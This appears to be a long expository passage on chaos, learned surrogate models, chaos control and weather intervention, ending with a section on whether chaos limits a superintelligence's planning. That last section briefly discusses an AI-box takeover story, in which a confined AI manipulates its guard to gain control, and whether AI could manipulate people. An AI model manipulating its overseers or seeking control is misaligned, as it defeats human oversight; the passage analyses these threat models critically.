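Drótos et al. (2015) define climate in a way that still works under such drift. They imagine many copies of the Earth with different starting states but the same external forcing, and calculate statistics across the copies at a single moment. After enough time, these statistics no longer depend on how the starting states were chosen. A model can simulate the copies, but observers have only one Earth and can't measure these statistics directly. They have to rely on averages over time, which mix the climates of different decades.

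Lorenz noticed that slow natural changes make the climate easier to predict from its present state but make its response to a change in outside conditions harder to predict. For example, a warm spell in the ocean that lasts for decades helps researchers forecast the next decade. But it also makes a model run of a few decades a poor sample of the long-run climate, so researchers need much longer runs to see the effect of carbon dioxide.

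### Tipping points

The hardest case is a system with more than one possible climate. Lorenz called a system intransitive if it has two or more possible sets of long-run statistics and chance determines which one it keeps forever. He called a system almost intransitive if it keeps one set for a long time and then switches to another by itself. He mentioned the conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example of this switching.

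A tipping point is a threshold in outside conditions beyond which one of the possible states disappears. The simplest example is

dx/dt = x − x³ + μ,

where x is the state and μ the outside condition. At μ = 0 there are two stable states, x = −1 and x = 1. Start at −1 and raise μ slowly. The state creeps upwards, reaching −0.58 when μ is 0.385. There the lower state vanishes, and x moves all the way to 1.15. Lowering μ back to 0 does not undo this, because x = 1 is stable too. The system returns to the lower state only after μ falls below −0.385. Researchers study whether large ice sheets and the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, behave in this way.

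Slower recovery from small disturbances is one possible warning sign that a threshold is getting closer. The system returns to its stable state at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at the start to zero at the threshold. But the rate falls fastest near the end, so at μ = 0.3, more than three-quarters of the way there, it is still 0.86. It also has to be measured from a noisy record while μ keeps changing. A large enough random disturbance can also tip the system before μ reaches the threshold.

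Models are of limited use in locating such thresholds. Lorenz observed that in a very simple climate model, changing one uncertain constant can add or remove a second climate, while the detailed models of his time were too slow to simulate long enough periods. Computers are much faster now, but the constants still have to come from observations, and detailed observations cover only the present climate. Past temperature projections have a good record, but that doesn't show that models can predict a threshold. In the equation above, a forecaster could predict the slow rise from −1 to −0.58 almost perfectly and have no warning of the jump that follows.

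## Learned surrogate models for expensive simulations

Ensembles and climate projections need many runs of the same kind of simulation, and each run can take a lot of computation. A surrogate model, usually a neural network, is trained to imitate a simulation or the system itself using much less computation. GraphCast and the other learned weather models are surrogates for the atmosphere, and engineers use surrogates for the flow of air past a car. A surrogate that could predict a system's distant future without computing the steps in between might be a way around computational irreducibility.

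### Where the speed comes from

In the simplest fluid solvers, the calculation becomes unstable if the fluid crosses more than about one grid cell per time step. Halving the cell width in a two-dimensional flow therefore requires four times as many cells and twice as many steps, or eight times as much computation.

A surrogate can take much larger time steps than a standard solver because it learns from examples how the state at one moment relates to the state much later. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared a network with a standard solver on a chaotic two-dimensional flow. On a 128 × 128 grid, the solver took 256 steps per unit of time and the network took one. A surrogate can also use a coarser grid if it learns the average effect of the motions the grid leaves out.

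A surrogate can also reduce computation by predicting only what the user wants. Huang and Stuart trained a network to predict the pressure on a car's surface from the car's shape. The solver computes the air flow in about 22 million cells around the car, repeating the calculation for 7,000 rounds until the flow settles. The network predicts only the pressure at 10,000 to 40,000 points on the surface. Its error was 12 to 13.5%, about the same as the solver's error after 2,000 rounds.

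Against these savings stands the cost of training. Suppose the developers need N examples, each of which takes one run of the solver at cost C. Training costs K, and each use of the finished surrogate costs c. After Q uses, the surrogate has saved money if

NC + K + Qc < QC, or Q > (NC + K)/(C − c).

The right-hand side is always larger than N, so a surrogate has to be used more times than it had training examples before it saves time overall, however fast it is. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for the seepage of fluid through porous ground in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*. For errors below 1%, the surrogate had to be used more than 30,000 times before it saved time overall. They also recalculated the speedup for the main application in the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a popular kind of surrogate.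 Each use was 440 times faster than the solver, but the whole job, including training, was only about 1.5 times faster. Learned weather models avoid much of this upfront computation because their training data, the ERA5 reanalysis, already existed.

### A Fourier neural operator, step by step

A neural operator is a network that turns one whole field, such as the flow at every point of a square, into another. Huang and Stuart's version for the two-dimensional flow works on the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point:

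1. The input is four numbers at each grid point: the present vorticity, the force that stirs the fluid, and the point's two coordinates. A learned formula, the same everywhere, expands these to 64 numbers.
2. A Fourier transform rewrites each of the 64 resulting fields as a sum of waves. The network keeps only the waves with at most 16 cycles across the square in each direction, mixes the 64 fields with a separate learned matrix for each wave, and transforms back. This carries information across the whole square at once.
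3. The network adds a local term, computed from the values and slopes at each point, because the short waves it dropped contain the fine detail. It passes the sum through a nonlinear function and adds the result to the fields it started with.
4. After four to six rounds of steps 2 and 3, another formula turns the 64 numbers at each point into the vorticity one unit of time later.

The training data were about 10,000 pairs of states from 200 simulations. The loss for each pair was the relative error, ‖true − predicted‖ / ‖true‖, where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of a field. For a longer forecast, the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, a procedure called a rollout. This also feeds any error back in, so Huang and Stuart trained the network on two consecutive steps.

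The average error was around 1% over rollouts of 30 steps. At the same accuracy, the network was about ten times faster than the solver on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. It was faster because a chip can do most of the work of one large step in parallel, while the solver has to take its small steps in sequence. The network did not clearly do less arithmetic.

The network's errors built up during a rollout, and training on three steps instead of two slowed the buildup but did not stop it. A solver becomes more accurate on a finer grid, but more training data helped the network less and less. In the seepage problem, going from 1,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold would take about 2,000 times as many examples.

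### Speed-ups against weak baselines

A tenfold gain is much smaller than the thousandfold gains many papers have reported. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared a learned solver for fluid equations with a standard one. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver was better, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

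McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The solvers must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation. Many articles broke the first rule by timing a less accurate network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. But a standard solver can also be made faster by making it less accurate. Making the cells of a two-dimensional grid four times wider reduces the work 64-fold, so the same solver could run 64 times faster on the coarser grid.

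They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. These are some of the results for the learned solvers:

| Problem | Original claim | With a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (Fourier neural operator) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (learned correction to a coarse solver) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
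| A substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly well-known articles on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where standard methods work best, so seven out of ten may overstate the problem across the field. They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Among the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Only 8% did in a sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers at this task.

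Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate. The first objection, at least, does not apply to the best learned weather models, because they match or beat the accuracy of the physics-based forecasts they replace. For other fluids, later benchmarks mostly support the criticism. Huang and Stuart followed both rules and left out the computation used for training, an omission that favours the networks, but standard solvers still won all three of their tests when high accuracy was required. Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that the Fourier neural operator beat another network, U-Net, on every task in one collection of tests, but on only 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third.

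### Forecast horizons in Lyapunov times

For chaotic systems, researchers usually report how long a surrogate's forecast stays close to the true trajectory, measured in Lyapunov times. Jaideep Pathak and colleagues started the current line of work in 2017 and 2018 with reservoir computers. A reservoir computer feeds data into a large network with fixed random connections, and training adjusts only the final step, which turns the network's state into a forecast. They tested the method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional model of phenomena such as a wrinkling flame front. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) reports good forecasts from data alone for about five Lyapunov times.

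*Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos* (2025) reached about ten Lyapunov times on the same equation by dividing the space among several reservoirs and compressing their inputs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) reached 11.9 with a different design, compared with 2.4 for a plain reservoir. These figures depend heavily on how much error is tolerated. The plain reservoir's forecast looked right by eye for about five Lyapunov times, twice its score.

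*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) reports the broadest comparison, of 24 methods on 135 chaotic systems. The best methods, which were large general-purpose networks with no built-in physics, stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one of them followed the well-known Mackey–Glass equation for about 22. The target in a 1991 forecasting competition was about one Lyapunov time. Methods designed for dynamical systems did better than the large networks when data were scarce.

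Gilpin describes these horizons as well beyond the classical ones. They do exceed those of earlier forecasting methods, but not the limit set by chaos. By the single-rate formula, a horizon of n Lyapunov times needs an initial error of e⁻ⁿ times the tolerance. The error must therefore be about 1/150 of the tolerance for five Lyapunov times, one in 1.2 million for 14 and one in 3.6 billion for 22. Simulated data can easily be that precise. The manager whose counts are accurate to 10%, and who can accept an error of 50%, would get only 1.6 Lyapunov times from a perfect model. The benchmark does show that a network can learn the rules of a simple chaotic system very accurately from its past behaviour.

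Gilpin's methods had to be trained on each system separately. Newer pretrained models can forecast a system they weren't trained on, given a short record of its behaviour. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, started from 129 known chaotic systems, randomly changed their parameters, coupled them in pairs and kept the combinations that were still chaotic. They trained their model on 20,000 of these and tested it on 9,300 others. Its short-term forecasts were more accurate than those of general time-series models many times its size. It also made usable forecasts for fluids, although all its training systems had only three variables.

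*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, which has about 10,000 parameters to Panda's 21 million and was trained on just 34 systems. Hemmer and Durstewitz cared more about reproducing a system's long-run behaviour than about forecasting accurately for as long as possible. In their tests, DynaMix reproduced long-run behaviour better than Panda and the other pretrained models, and it matched the best of them on forecasts ten steps ahead. Lai and colleagues found that Panda was more accurate than DynaMix in the short term.

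### Losing the trajectory but keeping the statistics

Pathak's reservoir computer kept producing realistic waves after its forecast had diverged from the true trajectory. The same can happen with a surrogate for the angle-doubling map. Suppose the surrogate doubles the angle at each step but then wrongly adds a millionth of a turn. After n steps its forecast is off by 2ⁿ − 1 millionths of a turn, which is more than a tenth of a turn by step 17. But doubling and adding a constant both leave evenly spread angles evenly spread, so the surrogate has exactly the same invariant measure as the true map. When its angles are converted to logistic-map populations, the population is still below 0.25 a third of the time.

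A system with a chaotic attractor pulls stray states back towards it, while small differences along the attractor grow. A surrogate that reproduces this pull can stay in the right region even when its position within that region is wrong, but this is not guaranteed. In the logistic map, for example, an error of less than 1% in r, from 3.8 to 3.83, replaces chaos with a cycle of three values.

Training only on the next step often fails to keep the statistics. Hemmer and Durstewitz found that general time-series models tend to settle on a constant value or repeat a piece of the record they were given. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, explain the copying by reducing DynaMix to almost nothing. Their rule finds the recorded state c that is closest to the present state z, looks up the state c′ that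 followed it, and forecasts

z′ = c′ + α(z − c).

One simple surrogate finds a similar past state in a record, takes the value that followed it, and adds α times the difference between the current and past states. If a record of the logistic map at r = 4 contains 0.30 followed by 0.84, and the population is now 0.32, the forecast is 0.84 with α = 0 and 0.872 with α = 1.6. The true value is 0.870. With α = 0, the forecast replays the record, so it must end in a cycle. With α above 1, small differences can grow, and the forecast can be chaotic. When the researchers fitted the rule to next-step errors, it often just copied the record. When they fitted it to the long-run distribution of states, it reproduced the chaos. The full version has only two parameters, yet its performance is competitive with that of large pretrained models.

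Another remedy is to train on long rollouts, but chaos makes this difficult. A slight change to one of the network's parameters can affect the state ten Lyapunov times later about 22,000 times as much as the next state, so the distant errors outweigh the nearer ones. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained DynaMix by repeatedly letting it run freely for a fixed number of steps, then resetting it to a state inferred from the data. The interval between resets has to be long enough to reveal bad long-run behaviour and short enough to keep the parameter updates stable. Adding noise to the training data, as in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022), also helps, because the examples then include recoveries from states slightly off the attractor.

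### Climate emulators in warmer climates

A surrogate for climate research only has to get the statistics of the weather right. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) built ACE2, a surrogate of the atmosphere that takes six-hour steps on a one-degree grid and simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing. It remains stable for any number of steps and reproduces the global temperature trends of the past 80 years. Reproducing those trends is less impressive than it sounds, because the user supplies the sea temperatures, which already contain much of the warming.

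A harder test is a climate that the network has not seen. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACE2 predicted cooling over land when researchers made the oceans 4 °C warmer without changing the carbon dioxide. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in its training data, so the data did not show which of them caused which effects. A version coupled to a simple ocean failed when researchers instead quadrupled the carbon dioxide suddenly. Its lower atmosphere finished warming in about 90 days, when it should have warmed gradually with the sea.

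Clark and colleagues corrected both faults with better training data. They ran nine more five-year simulations with the physics-based model, warming the sea steadily and changing the carbon dioxide to a random level every 30 days. After the emulator was trained on a mixture of old and new runs, its temperature map for the warmer oceans differed from the physics-based model's by only 0.22 °C. The emulator is still about 100 times faster than physics-based models. But in one of its four 1,000-year runs, the climate suddenly warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years, starting in year 506, for reasons the team does not yet understand.

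NeuralGCM, described in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023), keeps more of the physics. An ordinary solver computes the large-scale winds on a coarse grid, and a neural network adds the effects of clouds, radiation and small-scale motion, one column of air at a time. The developers trained the two parts together on forecasts of up to five days. For the single-forecast versions, the loss penalised forecast error, persistent bias and a wrong balance between large and small motions, to keep the forecasts from blurring.

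The built-in physics helps up to a point. GraphCast's forecasts got worse the further the test year was from its training years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. With oceans 1 or 2 °C warmer, NeuralGCM responded much as a physics-based model does, but at 4 °C its response differed greatly and its climate drifted. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) had already found that a network trained only on the present climate failed in one 4 °C warmer, but that a network trained on both could handle the temperatures in between.

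*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned or partly learned models, all trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The comparison excluded carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use its steady rise to identify the date and memorise when past El Niños occurred. The models simulated the recent climate about as well as a conventional model, although some warmed too slowly. Their predictions diverged in tests with oceans 2 and 4 °C warmer. No observations of such a climate exist, so these predictions can only be checked against physics-based models, which have errors of their own.

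Pretrained models can fail in a similar way near a tipping point. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that was heading for collapse. Panda followed the populations for several cycles but could not forecast them over the longer term.

### Do surrogates get around irreducibility?

These results are consistent with computational irreducibility. For both surrogates and solvers, a rollout twice as long takes twice as many steps. ACE2 takes about 1.5 million six-hour steps to simulate a thousand years. A tenfold or hundredfold speedup per step is very useful, but it is a constant factor, which the formal definition of irreducibility allows.

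Surrogates are also less accurate. An error of 1% may be fine for designing a car or estimating rainfall, but it makes a forecast of a chaotic system's exact state worthless within a few Lyapunov times. Much of a surrogate's speed comes from reusing earlier computation. The network interpolates between the simulation results it was trained on, much as Hashlife looks up squares it has already computed. This works only when new cases resemble the training examples. When Clark and colleagues wanted reliable results for a new combination of sea temperature and carbon dioxide, they had to run the slower model again.

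The network for car pressures comes closest to a real jump, since it gives the final answer without any of the solver's 7,000 iterations. But those iterations are steps the solver takes to find a steady flow, and they do not correspond to moments in the air's motion. No one has proved that the flows in these benchmarks are irreducible, so even a very large speed-up would not be a counterexample to irreducibility.

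A surrogate would challenge irreducibility if it could predict a system like rule 30 many steps ahead, from any starting state and with fixed accuracy, using an amount of computation that hardly grew with the number of steps. Wolfram tried neural networks on rule 30's centre column and found no such surrogate. If one succeeded, it would show that rule 30 has a shortcut, as rule 90 does, but other systems could still be irreducible.

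## Controlling chaotic systems with small perturbations

Surrogates and other forecasting models predict what a system will do if nobody interferes. Someone who can push a chaotic system can also greatly change its later state with a small push, because chaos magnifies a deliberate push just as it magnifies a measurement error. In the angle-doubling map, a shift of 1/2,048 of a turn grows to half a turn after ten steps. The same shift to a wheel turning at constant speed would still be 1/2,048 of a turn after a million steps, so moving the wheel half a turn ahead takes a shift of half a turn.

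### Holding a chaotic population steady

At r = 3.9 the logistic map is chaotic, but a population at exactly x* = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, would never change. This fixed point is the nonzero solution of x = 3.9x(1 − x). It is unstable because the slope of the map there is 3.9(1 − 2x*) = −1.9, so in each generation a small deviation changes sign and becomes about 1.9 times as large.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system at such a point with small changes to one parameter. Suppose a manager can change r by a small amount δr in each generation. Near the fixed point,

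x′ − x* ≈ −1.9(x − x*) + x*(1 − x*)δr.

The first term is the natural growth of the deviation. The second is the effect of changing r, and x*(1 − x*) is 0.19066. The two cancel if

δr = (1.9 / 0.19066)(x − x*) ≈ 9.97(x − 0.7436).

The approximation holds only near x*, so the manager leaves r alone until the population comes close. Akhmet and Fen (2017), in *Almost Periodicity in Chaos*, used this correction and limited it to 0.06 either way, about 1.5% of r. With that limit, the manager acts only when the population is within 0.006 of the fixed point. Here is a run that starts inside this range:

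| Generation | Without control | With control | r for the next step, with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.740000 | 3.8642 |
| 1 | 0.7504 | 0.743477 | 3.8989 |
| 2 | 0.7305 | 0.743590 | 3.9000 |
| 4 | 0.6955 | 0.743590 | 3.9000 |
| 6 | 0.5607 | 0.743590 | 3.9000 |
| 8 | 0.1474 | 0.743590 | 3.9000 |

After two generations the correction is almost zero, but the manager has to keep watching. When Akhmet and Fen switched the control off, the regular motion lasted about 50 more steps, roughly the time a computer's rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes to become visible if it grows 1.9-fold per step.

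Approximate counts are enough for the manager to hold the population steady indefinitely. If each count is accurate to 0.001, the correction leaves a deviation of at most about 0.002, which the manager corrects after the next count. A forecaster with only one such count would be off by 0.1 after about seven generations.

The method relies on chaos to bring the population close to the fixed point. If the population visited each range of values as often as it does at r = 4, it would come within 0.006 of the fixed point about once in 115 generations. Halving the permitted correction would double the wait. Random disturbances larger than about 0.006 knock the population away, and it wanders until it returns by chance. Ott and colleagues saw such bursts of wandering in simulations of another chaotic map, and the bursts became rarer as the noise got weaker.

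A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and the same method can hold the system on any of them. For example, *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) considers a cycle at r = 3.8 that alternates between 0.3737 and 0.8894. A non-chaotic system offers less choice. At r = 2, raising r by 1.5% only moves the steady population from 0.500 to 0.507.

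Ott and colleagues designed the method for experiments in which nobody knows the system's equations. The experimenter reconstructs the state from lagged measurements, then uses the same data to estimate the fixed point and the slopes around it. In a system with several variables, deviations grow in some directions and shrink in others, and the controller only has to cancel the growing deviations.

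### Delayed feedback

In 1992 Kestutis Pyragas proposed a method that does not require finding the target cycle in advance. If the cycle has period T, the controller adds a push of

K × (x(t − T) − x(t)),

where K is a constant. Once the system repeats every T, the two values are equal and the push disappears. An electronic circuit can do this with a delay line and no computation, and Boccaletti and colleagues describe an experiment on a circuit driven at about 10 million cycles per second.

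For the logistic map at r = 3.9, T is one generation, and in the linear approximation K must lie between −1 and −0.45. K is negative because the map reverses each deviation. At K = −0.7, a deviation shrinks by about 16% per generation on average, whereas the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke correction removes nearly all of it in one generation.

However, *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that Pyragas's method works only over a limited range of parameters and fails for a given cycle as the system becomes more strongly chaotic. The same linear approximation explains why, since no value of K can stabilize a fixed point of a one-variable map if each step multiplies a deviation by more than 1 or by less than −3.

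### Steering to a distant state

A chaotic system can take too long to come near the target on its own. Targeting uses small pushes to get it there sooner. In the angle-doubling map, a shift of at most 1/2,048 of a turn is enough to reach any chosen angle ten steps later, because ten doublings enlarge the shift to as much as half a turn in either direction.

Choosing that shift requires knowing the starting angle much more precisely than 1/2,048 of a turn, because the doublings magnify the measurement error as much as they magnify the shift. A single push much smaller than the measurement error therefore can't reliably steer the system to a chosen target. The controller can do better by measuring again along the way and correcting the course. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) gave a simple procedure for systems that behave roughly like a one-variable map, and showed that it works even with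 noise. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves that, under a condition on how the parameters affect the motion, small changes to them can steer a chaotic system to any state in some neighbourhood of its chaotic set.

Targeting can also change which of two outcomes occurs. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a map with two attractors, where about half the starting states lead to each. The border between the two groups is so intricate that a tiny error in the starting state often changes the outcome. The researchers computed many paths to the preferred attractor in advance, then nudged any state that came near one of them. Changing a parameter, normally 1.32, by at most 0.01 raised the share of states reaching the preferred attractor from 50% to about 70%.

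### How much a controller must measure

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information that control requires. *Control Capacity* (2017) states it for the system

x′ = ax + u + noise,

where u is the controller's push and |a| is greater than 1, so deviations grow. If the controller receives R bits of information about the state per step, it can keep x within bounds if and only if R is greater than log₂|a|.

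Suppose the controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w, and that the noise can vary by 1. One step later, the interval is |a|w + 1 wide. The push can move this interval but not narrow it. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts contains x, which reduces the width to (|a|w + 1)/2^R. If 2^R is no larger than |a|, the width grows without limit. If 2^R is larger, the width settles at 1/(2^R − |a|). For a = 3, one bit per step is not enough, but with two bits the width settles at 1.

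This connects control with the loss of information in a forecast. At r = 4, the logistic map multiplies a small deviation from its nonzero fixed point by −2, so holding the system there requires just over one bit of information per step. A forecast also loses one binary digit of precision per step, but a forecaster needs all the digits in the first measurement, while a controller can collect them from many rough measurements.

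The theorem assumes that the push can be as large as necessary and takes effect immediately. If errors grow in several independent directions, the controller needs enough bits for all of them together and pushes that act on each one. These requirements are easy to meet for a single population and much harder to meet for an atmosphere.

### From a metal ribbon to a comet

William Ditto and two colleagues first used the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method in an experiment in 1990. They clamped a thin, 10-centimetre metal ribbon upright in a magnetic field. The field changes the ribbon's stiffness, and oscillating the field 0.85 times per second made the ribbon sway chaotically. Boccaletti and colleagues report that Ditto's team mapped the motion from 2,350 measurements, then held it in a regular cycle for more than 200,000 oscillations, about 64 hours. The largest correction was 9%. This long run is strong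 evidence that the method can work despite real noise and measurement error.

Other researchers controlled lasers, chemical reactions and electronic circuits. One experiment used a ring-shaped tube of fluid heated in its lower half. The fluid's motion roughly follows Lorenz's three convection equations. Adjusting the heater according to the temperature difference across the ring suppressed the irregular reversals of the flow.

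Heart tissue required a different version of the method. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel et al., 1992) describes experiments on pieces of the wall between the lower chambers of a rabbit's heart. The researchers added ouabain, a drug that disturbs the heartbeat, and about 85% of the pieces eventually beat irregularly. They could not change any property of the tissue fast enough for the original method, so they changed the timing of the beats instead. A computer monitored the beats for 5 to 60 seconds to find the unstable regular rhythm, then triggered some beats early with electric pulses. It could not delay a beat, but triggering beats early was enough to make the irregular beating periodic. The result does not prove that the beating was chaotic, because feedback can also steady an unstable rhythm disturbed by noise.

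A whole heart in fibrillation is harder to control, because irregular waves travel through it in many places at once. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart* explains that controlling this kind of chaos takes many control sites. An ordinary defibrillator avoids the problem by shocking the whole heart with 1,000 volts. The institute's researchers found that natural irregularities in the tissue can act as control sites for much weaker shocks.

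The group that had produced chaos in flour beetle populations also reduced the population swings. In 2001, Robert Desharnais and colleagues reported using the beetle equations to find the combinations of larvae, pupae and adults at which adding a few adults would dampen later fluctuations. Cultures given adults at those moments stayed well below the peaks of untouched cultures. Adding adults at other times did not have this effect.

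Spacecraft navigators used the same sensitivity before the method had a name. NASA launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to observe the solar wind from near a point between the Earth and the Sun. A small push there can greatly change a spacecraft's later path. In 1982, its controllers began to redirect it with the little fuel it had left. It gained speed from five passes by the Moon and flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985. A spacecraft is nearly ideal for control because its controllers know the forces on it, can track it accurately and can push it with an engine. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method to the related problem of keeping a spacecraft near a chosen orbit.

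### Weather control in simulation

The idea of controlling the weather is almost as old as computer forecasting. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* attributes the line "All unstable processes, we shall control" to John von Neumann and dates it to around 1950. In 2002 Ross Hoffman proposed using the atmosphere's chaos to control the weather. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), he suggested that small perturbations might change how the weather develops.

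Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced a way to test such ideas in 2022, which they called a control simulation experiment. One model run plays the part of the real weather, and the controller sees it only through imperfect observations. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep Lorenz's three-variable model circulating in one direction. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Estimate the present state from the observations, and start an ensemble of forecasts from it.
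2. Find the "best" member, which keeps to the desired behaviour, and the "worst", which departs from it.
3. Take the difference between the two, shrink it to a small fixed size, and add it to the run that represents reality.
4. Observe again and repeat.

*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that the earlier method worked best with a push of size 0.05 and forecasts 300 steps ahead, in a model whose variables range over tens of units. That method failed with forecasts shorter than 200 steps. The paper's own method, which uses information from the whole ensemble instead of two members, kept the model on one side with smaller pushes and also worked with shorter forecasts.

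The atmosphere is far more complex than a three-variable model. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) points out that most of these control experiments used toy models, while earlier studies of modifying cyclones mostly ignored chaos. In the paper's cyclone simulations, reducing the water vapour near the surface about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre weakened the storm.

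Much of the recent work comes from Japan, where the government's Moonshot research programme is looking for ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) compares ways of searching for a useful change to the air in one grid cell of a weather model. The change is made either once or repeatedly as new observations arrive. *Guided Diffusion Sampling* uses learned weather models rather than physics-based ones, which take too much computation for large searches. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026), which the Moonshot programme also funded, studies synchronization, in which a signal from one chaotic system makes another follow it.

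### What stops weather control outside simulation

The first obstacle is producing the perturbation physically. The 2025 comparison of search methods changes the simulated air directly, without assuming any way to do this in reality. In the cyclone simulations, the effective region lies on a circle about 1,600 kilometres in circumference, so even a narrow band along it covers a huge area of ocean. Changing the air's temperature also takes a lot of energy. Vonich and Hakim's corrections to GraphCast's initial conditions were typically a third of a degree. Warming a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres square by that much takes about 110 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's power stations generate in a day.

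An earlier push could be smaller because its effect would have more time to grow. But the controller would have to predict further ahead to choose the right push, and errors in measurements of today's weather would also grow during that time. Smaller pushes therefore require better observations, at least of the features that grow fastest. The controller would also need to keep observing and pushing in many places, as in a fibrillating heart, and a new disturbance can spread through a thunderstorm within hours.

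Model error is another problem, because a push that works in a model may depend on the model's faults, as Vonich and Hakim's corrections partly did. Learned models also lack the butterfly effect, so they are poorly suited to finding pushes that rely on it. Larger disturbances may transfer better, as they did from a learned model to a physics-based one in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*.

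Even a successful push would be hard to recognise. In 1969 the American project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Debbie from aircraft, and the winds weakened by about 30%. Researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken this much without seeding. They could rerun a simulated storm without the push, but a test on real hurricanes would require many storms, with some chosen at random to be left alone. If pushes reduced the chance of a hurricane hitting a certain coast from 30% to 20%, a trial would need about 290 storms with a push and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

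## What the limits mean for long-range planning by a superintelligence

Steering a hurricane would take more observations and more energy, and greater intelligence would not directly supply either. Several writers have argued more broadly that chaos or computational irreducibility limits how far ahead a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task) could plan, and therefore how much it could achieve.

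### The argument from chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a planner with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Because it can never measure anything perfectly, its forecasts of a chaotic system's exact state eventually fail. Any task that depends on such forecasts therefore has a limit on skill that more intelligence cannot raise. Heninger and Johnson accept that people are far below this limit at many tasks, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of chaotic systems better than people do, unless those statistics change unpredictably.

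A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Almost everyone learns perfect tic-tac-toe as a child, so more intelligence adds nothing. In chess, computers have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces. The page also discusses a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something to its guard, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI in control. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because some link in the chain would depend on something chaotic. That is a good objection to this plan, but AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's concerns about AI depend on a plan like it.

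AI Impacts also argues that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. Chaotic activity in neurons has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. But differences in the firing of neurons need not change what a person does. A driver will probably stop at a red light whichever neuron fires first, just as Mercury's orbit, though chaotic, is likely to last for thousands of Lyapunov times. Fraudsters already manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false" and considers the weaker claim that some of it is unpredictable.

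The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the argument to companies and countries. They expect intelligence to help less as the horizon gets longer, because eventually a complicated model predicts no better than a rule of thumb. An AI chief executive would therefore have little or no advantage over a human one with AI engineers and advisers. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but those who later ran large companies scored only 0.85 above.

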